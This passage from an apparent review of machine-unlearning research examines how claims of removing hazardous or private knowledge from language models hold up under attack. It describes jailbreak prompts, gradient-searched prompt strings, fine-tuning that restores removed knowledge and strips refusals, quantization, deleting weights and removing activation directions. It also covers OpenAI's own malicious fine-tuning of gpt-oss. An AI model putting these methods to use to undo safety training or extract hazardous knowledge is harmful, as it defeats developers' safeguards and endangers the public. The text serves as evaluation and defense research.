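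Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested BLADE more widely and call it "resilient" to four types of black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The four are reworded questions, two jailbreak prompts (written to get past a model's restrictions), membership inference, and GCG, the automated search for odd text that Li and colleagues used on RMU. But GCG uses gradients to choose its text, and computing them requires access to the model's weights. Someone with that access could also fine-tune the model, a stronger attack that the "black-box" label excludes.

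The GCG test was also small, with 25 questions for each forget set and 200 search steps per question, less than a tenth of the 2,500 steps that Li and colleagues allowed. With two authors to forget, the attack succeeded on none of the 25 questions against BLADE and on one against PDU. Zero successes in 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11% (95% upper bound), so the test can't distinguish the two methods.

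Toufikuzzaman and colleagues write that BLADE leads on jailbreak prompts at every forget-set size, but their appendix shows a clear lead only on the two smaller sets. On the largest, BLADE is at 2.6%, level with PDU and slightly behind NPO, an older method, at 2.0%, though that gap is too small to matter in practice.

### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

BLADE did much worse under fine-tuning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained the unlearned models on the forget set for one pass. BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average, and PDU's fell by 61%. The test used one learning rate and one random seed.

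The BLADE paper reports in its main text that performance degrades under relearning, calls BLADE "susceptible" to it in the limitations section, and gives the figures in an appendix. But someone who reads only the abstract would learn that existing methods "struggle with robustness" and that BLADE does better, with no mention of relearning. The robustness in the abstract mostly means that training stays stable as forget sets grow or deletion requests accumulate, which is useful but has nothing to do with attackers.

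The 69% is also weaker evidence against BLADE than it looks. Without running the same attack on a retrained reference model, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from knowledge BLADE left behind and how much from knowledge the attack added.

Many defences for open-weight models, unlike BLADE, are built to withstand fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. They add that the best of the defences hold for only around several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

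The two figures differ by a factor of ten or more, but one is in examples and the other in steps. Each step uses a batch of examples, so an attack of 300 steps uses 2,400 examples with batches of 8 and 19,200 with batches of 64. Depending on the batch sizes, the two figures could describe attacks of the same length.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing tamper resistance, omits the difference in units when it cites this comparison, giving it as thousands or tens of thousands of steps against several hundred steps. This makes the contrast stronger than the original wording supports, which is the same kind of slip that critics find in papers on defences. Casper is an author of both papers, so *TamperBench* is not independent confirmation of the earlier one.

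Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps, and that methods designed to resist tampering have also failed under outside testing. They cite thirteen papers together for the contrast between reported results and outside tests, so a reader can't tell from the sentence which defence fell short of its own reported figure, or by how much. They add that defences that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

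A defence that withstands many attack steps may still not protect much. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. As evidence that some models resist attacks of this length, they cite two 2025 studies of filtering hazardous material out of the original training data. Casper and O'Brien co-wrote one of these studies with others, so the figure of thousands of steps comes partly from developers measuring their own defence, a practice the review warns about elsewhere.

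Even when researchers agree on the length of an attack, they often measure different things afterwards. Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with four defences and six measures:

| Defence | Safety measures used, of three | Ability measures used, of three |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | None | MMLU |
| Vaccine | BeaverTails | MMLU, SST2 |
| Representation Routing | None | Open LLM Leaderboard |
| Latent adversarial training | StrongREJECT, GPT-4 as judge | None |

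BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers labelled for harmfulness, and StrongREJECT scores how useful a reply is to someone making a harmful request. SST2 tests whether a model correctly classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the Open LLM Leaderboard averages several general tests. No two of the four papers use the same safety measure, so these measures can't be used to rank how safe the four defences are. The only measure of ability that any two share is MMLU, which the papers on TAR and Vaccine both use.

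The grid makes the papers look a little more haphazard than they are, because "None" means only none of these three measures. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the safety of TAR with WMDP and a separate set of harmful requests. The Open LLM Leaderboard has also included MMLU in its average. The four papers are a small selection from the field, since Hossain and colleagues estimate that researchers have proposed dozens of defences.

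The choice of measure affects the result, though. Hossain and colleagues found that, across tampered models, rises in the StrongREJECT score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with rises in three other measures of harmfulness. With correlations that low, one defence could easily beat another on StrongREJECT and lose to it on a different measure.

Nearly all this work also concerns fine-tuning, so a paper that reports "tamper resistance" has usually tested resistance to only that form of tampering. People who have a model's weights can also delete some of them, store them at lower precision or merge them with another model's weights, and each of these changes can weaken the model's safety. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against attackers who use such changes deliberately.

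### A failure in the abstract

Some researchers report their bad results prominently. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) addresses data poisoning in image classifiers, where a mark or pattern in an image, called the trigger, makes the classifier put the image into a class the attacker chose. The method leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. It checks whether each new image's internal features are unusually far from those of ordinary images. If they are, it replaces those features with an average taken from ordinary images outside the attacker's chosen class.

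The defence cut the average attack success rate across four kinds of trigger from 99.5% to 7.1%. The rate was still 27.7% for WaNet, which warps the image slightly, so the other three must have been close to zero. The defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95.4% to 89.2% overall, and from 96.9% to 84.7% in the class that the attacker had targeted.

Yu states in the abstract that these four triggers are non-adaptive. The abstract also lists failures that "define the method's scope", which occurred on a dataset of 3D shapes, on two of the eight network designs tested, and against WaNet and an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack is the most important because the defence works only if triggered images look unusual inside the network, and an attacker who knows this will try to make them look ordinary.

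Yu also reports using some triggered images to choose the method's settings, though the method uses none once deployed. Yu describes the aim as "behavioral unlearning" and separates it from certified deletion of data. The word "unlearning" still overstates what the method does, because a classifier whose weights never change has not forgotten anything.

Although clear reporting does not make InstantForget perform better under attack, a company choosing a defence would learn from the paper's abstract that the method fails against an informed attacker. To learn how BLADE fares under relearning, the company would have to find one sentence near the end of the experiments and look up the numbers in the appendix.

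### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers who publish a model's weights also have to choose what to test. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI assumed that people could remove its refusals and tried to measure how dangerous the modified model could be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study.

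Wallace and colleagues are unusually explicit about their threat model. They assume an attacker who has technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards chosen behaviour), the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this role themselves, applying OpenAI's own training methods to a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model.

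They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals down to almost zero without harming its general abilities. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material that included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, while blocking websites that contained the solutions.

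The released version scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate human expert baseline of 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have recorded a perfect safety score without finding out what the model knew.

To judge whether the release would add to existing risk, Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with others already available. They mainly used o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two were about equal on average, and gpt-oss scored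 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.

The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where the model had to chain several attack steps, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to draw out more ability, but none added more than four percentage points.

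OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but would not substantially advance them. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The conclusion is narrower than a claim that the safeguards are robust, and it would hold even if users removed all of the model's refusals immediately after release.

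The study also examines one of OpenAI's own precautions. The company had roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets when it first trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction and performed about as well on general tests, and found similar scores in biology. The reduction therefore seems to have had little effect, although it left about half the text in place and the two models may differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues point to other studies in which filtering did reduce knowledge of biological risks, and suggest that the details of the filter matter.

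The term "worst-case" in the title of Wallace and colleagues' paper is too strong for any study of this kind, because researchers can only find the strongest attack among those they try. The true worst case may be worse, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try training the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack.

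OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, which probably made them look less dangerous than they could be and made gpt-oss's contribution look larger. This error works against OpenAI's conclusion that the contribution is small. The paper also raises a different weakness in the comparison. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one released, a series of small steps can lead to a dangerous model without any single release failing the test.

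OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it was deciding whether to release its own product. Outside organisations gave feedback, and SecureBio helped with some of the testing. But Wallace and colleagues kept the fine-tuned weights private and described the training only in outline, to avoid helping real attackers. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders would have to build their own version of the attack to check the findings.

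### What other developers publish

Few developers report anything comparable. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, among those that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model family from that year, as of October. These families include Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

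| Safety practice | Model families whose documents mention it, of ten |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

gpt-oss is the only family with tampering tests. Casper and colleagues also checked the documentation of several image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes, and found no tampering tests. The six mentions of data selection range from a sentence or two for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some concern data for later safety training, which may improve tamper resistance less than keeping material out of the original training data.

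Casper and colleagues recorded whether a document mentions a practice, not how well the developer carried it out, so they warn against reading the table as a scorecard. A developer may have run tampering tests and kept the results private. Their survey ends in October 2025, so it can't show whether practice has improved since then.

A developer that publishes no tampering tests and makes no claim about tamper resistance isn't overclaiming, though it gives users no evidence either way. Papers like *BLADE* and *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* do make claims, but their tests are too weak to establish them. The claims may still be true, and finding out whether they are false requires testing the models again with different questions or a stronger attack.

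## When a drop in benchmark accuracy is read as removal

Changing the questions in a test is often enough to overturn a claim of removal. Researchers have done this by asking two things at once or asking the same thing several times, and they have also overturned claims by running a compressed copy of the model. An ordinary user might do any of these things.

### Several ways to fail an exam

A model that scores about 25% on a four-option test may have lost the knowledge, but it may also be avoiding the question, producing broken text, or failing only on that format. The score looks the same in every case.

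In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained with NPO, which teaches a model to give unwanted answers less probability than before. The model scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it over 90% of the time. When they removed the options and let it write freely, it produced gibberish. A model that had never learned the biology might also choose "I don't know", but it would still write normal sentences, so at least part of the low score probably comes from damage to the model's output.

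The format of the test can matter just as much. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reports results on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, for a model trained to say that it didn't know the answers. The model's score fell from 76.4 to 25.7 on direct questions, but only from 85.9 to 76.6 on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that two thirds of the knowledge was gone, when the training had mostly taught the model to turn down questions.

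### A virus in an algebra question

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, assumed the weakest adversary they considered reasonable, someone with no bad intentions who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's own topics. They first reviewed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82% judged success with one set of questions the model should fail and another it should still pass. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

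For WMDP, they took the MMLU questions that measure retained ability and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the unlearning documents. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct. The change should not make a question harder, and the original Zephyr-7B generally scored higher after it. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 points in college biology, which left it close to random guessing. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training scored below random guessing in every category.

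This test measures retained ability, but it also affects how to read the forget score. The RMU model could answer many of these questions until one virus-related term appeared among the options. WMDP's own questions are full of such terms, so the same disruption could explain the low score there, whether or not the knowledge is still in the weights.

The effect depends on the term and the method. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same group, drew the replacement from a long list of terms, so an abstract algebra question might offer "Mpro", a coronavirus enzyme, as an answer. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a much smaller drop. Gradient ascent, NPO and another method, SCRUB, each changed by less than one point. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the forbidden terms less probable, which makes the new option easier to reject. So the weakness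 seems specific to methods that scramble activations.

### Two questions in one prompt

For TOFU, Thaker and colleagues combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. In one pair, the model had to name an author born in Astana, whom it should have forgotten, and another born in Accra, whom it should still know. A retrained reference model correctly named only the second.

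The unlearned models did badly when a prompt combined a forget-set question with a retained one. In one example, a model trained to prefer refusals refused both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then corrupts the model's input, named both authors correctly, including the one it should have forgotten. Over the whole test, both methods tended to treat the combined prompt as forbidden, and their scores on the retained questions fell sharply. Gradient ascent scored about the same with and without the extra question, but its score was already lower.

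Hu and colleagues repeated this with other benchmarks, measuring how much of the original model's answer to a harmless question survived in the unlearned model's answer. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, the score was 0.31 when they asked the harmless question alone and 0.14 when they put a Harry Potter question before it. For NPO on RWKU, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.05.

These figures probably overstate the damage, because the results table gives no score for the original model on combined questions to serve as a control. That model's answers also change when questions are combined. In one example, its explanation of Euler's theorem shares almost no wording with the one it gave when asked about the theorem alone. Some of the drop would therefore have happened without any unlearning. Thaker and colleagues' TOFU test is less prone to this problem because it scores replies against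 fixed correct answers.

### Sorting questions instead of forgetting

A method can do well on most of these benchmarks by detecting which set a question belongs to and spoiling its answers to one set. This is easy when the two sets cover clearly different subjects, but it fails when one prompt contains both or when a harmless question includes a suspicious word. Real questions don't divide so neatly. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines, an ordinary medical question about a toxin that could be used as a weapon. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, repeats the warning that separate sets make unlearning look better than it is.

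Thaker and colleagues showed that a simple filter can exploit the split between forgotten and retained authors in TOFU. Their filter searches each question and reply for the full name of a forgotten author and returns a refusal if it finds one. With 2 or 10 authors to forget, it blocked every question about them. With 20, it blocked 99.7%, missing one question that used only a surname. It never blocked a question about a retained author. The filter did not change the underlying model, which still contained all the information it was supposed to forget. As they acknowledge, a fixed refusal would fail TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, but it would pass the tests in the many papers that only check whether correct answers disappear.

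ECO's developers exploited the split by accident. They trained the WMDP classifier on the benchmark's questions, and the testing software put a line naming the topic before each one. The names of harmless topics often contained "college" and those of hazardous topics didn't, so the classifier learned to rely on that word. It sorted the questions perfectly with the line in place, but when Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random. This result is for the first version of ECO, from June 2024.

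They also trained a simple classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the rest. Blocking the questions it flagged reduced biology accuracy to 31.7% and left MMLU at 54.1%, compared with 31.2% and 57.1% for RMU. So a filter that removes nothing from the model can come close to RMU's biology result. The classifier failed when they trained it on WMDP's unlearning documents instead of its questions, which suggests that it had learned what the test questions look like rather than how to recognize hazardous knowledge.

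### Asking again

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so a question gets the same answer every time. Deployed chatbots usually pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so they can still give an answer that never appears in a greedy test.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@$k$, the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples:

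$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

$S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten answer appears in sample $j$. If each sample leaks either all of the answer or none of it, and each leaks independently with probability $p$, the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^k$. With a 5% leak rate, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% over 10 samples ($1-0.95^{10}$) and about 96% over 64 ($1-0.95^{64}$).

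The calculation assumes that every question leaks equally often. In practice, a few questions leak a lot and others hardly at all, so the share that leak at least once rises more slowly with repeated attempts. LUNAR edits one weight matrix so that the model replies "I don't know" to questions about forgotten material. In an independent re-test on a forget set of invented legal contracts, the model gave the forgotten answer in about 5% of single attempts. For about 30% of questions, it gave that answer at least once in 16 attempts. Equal leak rates would have given 56%.

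The re-test then shifted the model's activations in the layer that LUNAR had edited, using only the difference between prompts the model refused and prompts it answered. This raised single-attempt recovery to 45%. Since the shift contained none of the missing answers, the recovered ones must still have been in the model. Further training with rewards for correct answers reached 60%, but that is weaker evidence because the rewards gave information about the answers.

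In their main TOFU experiment, Reisizadeh and colleagues chose 20 authors for a small Llama model to forget and drew 200 answers per question. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows the average leak for some of the models.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
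| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

LoUK, another unlearning method, looks excellent with one sample and poor with 128. But with 128 samples, even the retrained reference model "leaks" on 62% of questions. It never saw the forgotten authors, so these must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the classifier. The same thing happens with news articles. When the retrained model was asked which bus route would replace the 666 to Hel in Poland, its most revealing answer in 64 samples was 669, which is correct but not hard to guess.

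Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods "fail to achieve true forgetting in practice". Their table supports this for GradDiff and NPO, which stay above the retrained reference at every number of samples, but not for LoUK, which stays below it. Their own method, RULE-GradDiff, samples answers during training and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Like BLADE, it suppresses correct answers well below the level of the reference.

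Greedy tests can miss correct answers that a model still gives under random sampling. Under greedy decoding, one unlearned model gave no correct answer to 81% of the forget questions, but with random sampling it answered those same questions correctly 10.7% of the time. Its accuracy on the other 19% fell from 100% to 62.4%, so its average barely moved, and comparing only averages would have hidden both changes.

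Repeated sampling is less useful for multiple-choice tests. A model that picks among four options at random has a 94% chance of choosing the right one at least once in ten attempts, so a rising score may only reflect guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested RMU with free-form answers, which are much harder to guess. Another model rated the answers, and hazardous information still appeared more often as the number of samples grew.

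### Knowledge that returns when weights are rounded

Models commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer possible values, 256 with 8 bits or 16 with 4 bits. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from about 14 GB to about 3.5 GB, which fits on many home computers, so people quantize open models just to run them.

Zhang and colleagues quantized models that had undergone unlearning of news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that also protect retained abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits had little effect. The table shows how closely some of the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the original text, where 100 is a perfect match.

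| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping outputs on retained text close to the original's | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on retained text | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO, with ordinary training on retained text | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Recovery after compression is stronger evidence of suppression than most attacks provide. Rounding a model's weights cannot add any knowledge of Harry Potter, and the retrained reference does no better on Harry Potter after compression. The text must therefore have survived in the unlearned models' weights.

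Zhang and colleagues say that the first gradient ascent model in the table goes from 13% to about 89% of its original knowledge, but the 89% comes from dividing its score of 75.6 by the compressed original's 85.3. The figure would be 76% against the uncompressed original, which is still a very large recovery.

The explanation lies in how rounding works. With $N$ bits, each weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

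where $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring permitted values. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a largest weight of 200, which makes the gap 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8. Suppose unlearning moves a weight by 1. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the move changes its rounded value 4% of the time with 4 bits and 64% of the time with 8. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same account of the failure. When most weights round to the values they would have had anyway, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original.

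Unlearning methods keep their changes small because large ones damage the model. The popular benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B's original training peaked at 0.0003. Rounding during compression also reverses some of the damage from unlearning. On the news articles, one model's score on retained knowledge rose from 23.1 to 45.8 after compression.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar recovery with RMU, from 14.2 to 50.5 on the Harry Potter passages. But their RMU model was already broken before compression, scoring zero on retained knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about RMU as its developers tuned it.

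To make unlearning survive compression, Zhang and colleagues tried making bigger changes to the model, using a higher learning rate on only the parts most involved with the forget set. NPO's score on the Harry Potter passages then stayed at zero after compression, but its full-precision score on retained knowledge fell from 57.0 to 46.1. One of the gradient ascent models lost almost all its ability to answer general trivia questions. The researchers describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings.

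Later papers report better results. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights, concentrates the unlearning in small added matrices, and merges these into the model before compression. It reports that this preserved forgetting much better at 4 bits than ordinary fine-tuning did. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, but some loss of general ability at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports no recovery on the Harry Potter books and a small recovery on news articles, where the score for copied text rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for facts from 19.4 to 28.8.

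Some unlearning methods withstand quantization, although these are developers' tests of their own work. Passing the test shows that the changes to the weights are too large for rounding to erase. It doesn't establish removal, because a large change, like a small one, can suppress knowledge without removing it.

### What a low score is good for

A drop in benchmark accuracy is valid evidence about how a model answers that kind of question under the test conditions. WMDP's developers claimed little more than this for their benchmark, and warned that relying on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues found that several later papers did rely on it alone.

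For someone using a hosted chatbot, the model's behaviour may be all that matters, because the company decides how to compress the model and how randomly it samples, and users can't change the weights. Sampling settings can greatly affect leakage. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to only the most probable words, leakage on TOFU hardly rose even with 128 attempts. Thaker and colleagues accept that filters on a model's inputs and outputs can work well in practice, possibly better than changing its weights.

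A company relying on this defence still has to test the service it runs, with the same compression and sampling settings and with questions like those its users ask. At a 5% leak rate, about 50 of every thousand answers leak, even though the risk on any one question may look acceptable. The combined questions matter too, because the person who gets gibberish may be an ordinary user, such as a patient asking about Botox. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can choose their own compression and sampling settings, so the company's test results may not apply to the model they run.

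## When one kind of attack is taken as proof

Two groups of researchers tested RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, and came to opposite conclusions. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, attacked eight unlearning methods with reworded prompts and wrote that RMU shows "robust knowledge removal". Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned an RMU model on five short texts and recovered nearly all of its biology score. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because the reworded prompts test what people can get by typing, and only the fine-tuning tests whether the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

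### Rewording the question or changing the model

Jang and colleagues asked WMDP's biology questions as a conversation, as a poem, in translation, without technical terms, and after irrelevant filler text in several languages. One method, ELM, trains a model to imitate someone without expertise. The ELM model scored about 30% on the plain questions but 57.3% when Hindi filler came first, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. RMU stayed near 30% with every rewording, and linear probes also found nothing useful in its activations.

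RMU's score depends partly on how Jang and colleagues counted replies without a valid answer letter. Only 40% of RMU's replies had one, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored the rest as random guesses with a 25% chance of being correct, which gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31% overall.

Łucki and colleagues attacked the RMU model that its developers had released, also based on Zephyr-7B. The last column shows how much of the lost accuracy each attack recovered:

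| Attack on the RMU model | WMDP biology (%) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 0% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 6% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 70% |
| Deleting 0.9% of the weights | 54.0 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6 | 92% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4 | 94% |
| Removing one direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7 | 101% |
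| Original model, for comparison | 64.4 | |

For the five forget-set samples, the calculation is

$$\frac{62.4 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{32.5}{34.5} \approx 94\%$$

Feng and colleagues cite this result but mistakenly say that the five samples came from the retain set, which makes the attack look more impressive than it was. The retain-set result used ten samples and was slightly lower. Still, five biology abstracts can hardly contain the answers to the 410 or so extra questions the model got right, although fine-tuning can teach a model in less obvious ways.

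The two papers' results are consistent because RMU leaves the model's later layers intact and only feeds them noise. A poem about a pathogen still mentions the pathogen, so it still triggers the noise, and a probe that reads the activations finds only noise. A little fine-tuning can remove the noise, and the later layers then work normally. Łucki and colleagues found that removing the noise direction at just the three edited layers recovered all the lost accuracy.

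They needed the original model to calculate that direction precisely, and someone who has the original has no reason to attack the unlearned copy. The 64.7% is therefore evidence about where the knowledge is. Using only the unlearned model, they reached 54.6%, which is closer to what an attacker could achieve this way.

The table also includes a prompt attack that worked. Łucki and colleagues used the model's weights to search for a long string of text that, placed before any question, would keep the noise from starting. They optimised it on six questions, and it raised accuracy on the whole benchmark to 53.9%. So Jang and colleagues' results show only that RMU resists the rewordings they tried, not that it resists prompt attacks in general. However, the strings that recovered the most accuracy did not necessarily restore normal conversation, and others made the model fluent but often wrong.

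Other methods seem to hide knowledge in similar ways. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, comparing the probabilities of the full answers instead of the letters A to D. Fourteen of the models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. In the methods that looked best on the ordinary test, cybersecurity text triggered a disruption inside the model. For two methods, removing one direction from the activations raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

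### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at eight points during each. With the public TAR model, this made 65 models. They ran five prompt attacks on each one, and six tampering attacks that changed activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned the model.

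The table shows the best version of some of the methods. Representation rerouting pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their usual directions, and representation noising makes them resemble random noise. The score in the last column is for answering open-ended questions and depends on fluent writing.

| Method | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Open answers (out of 10) |
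|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The best tampering attack on representation rerouting gained 40 points, while the best of the five prompt attacks gained two, so testing with only the prompt attacks would have made the method look extremely robust. TAR held up against nearly all the fine-tuning attacks, but the version tested could barely write, so Che and colleagues don't consider its resistance much of an achievement.

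Che and colleagues say in the abstract that fine-tuning can "easily" undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. Their appendix lists nine fine-tuning attacks, four of which ran for 25 or 50 steps, so the abstract is slightly imprecise. Their main point still holds, because one attack raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods with a single step on 64 biology papers from the retain set.

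They also found that a model's resistance to one prompt attack mostly predicts its resistance to another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly, both with prompt attacks and with each other. Even the two main kinds of fine-tuning, one updating all the weights and the other only a small added set, gave quite different results.

Fine-tuning was more useful as a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack whose details most of the team did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because all 65 models come from the same original and most are successive versions of one another.

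### Choosing which attacks to run

These correlations suggest that a long list of attacks can be less thorough than it looks. The prompt attacks GCG and AutoPrompt both use the model's gradients to search for effective text. Their results correlated at 0.88, so one attack's results account for about 77% (0.88 squared) of the variation in the other's. An evaluator who has already run GCG would usually learn more from a fine-tuning attack than from AutoPrompt.

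Che and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the strongest prompt attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks. When they used four attacks as predictors, allowing some to be tampering attacks raised their measure of accuracy from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is modest, and there was none when they predicted the average prompt attack. The best predictive sets of three attacks all combined prompt attacks with at least one tampering attack.

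One tampering attack isn't enough either. Łucki and colleagues recovered everything from RMU by removing a direction from the activations. The LessWrong post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a similar attack on a variant of RMU, using the direction that controls ordinary refusals. The attack recovered nothing, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that this direction had little to do with the unlearning. Someone who had run only that test could easily have reported that the variant withstands attacks on its activations.

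*Red teaming LLM unlearning* reports that LUNAR, the method that trains a model to say "I don't know", also looked robust under standard evaluation, even against attackers with full access to the model. An activation shift later recovered many of its answers, and it required neither the original model nor knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed.

A sensible minimum would be to test one strong attack from each group: reworded prompts, optimised prompts, changes to activations and fine-tuning. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly states that unlearning should ideally withstand attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning. The result to report for each model is that of the strongest attack, not the average across attacks.

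### A leakage score without a reference

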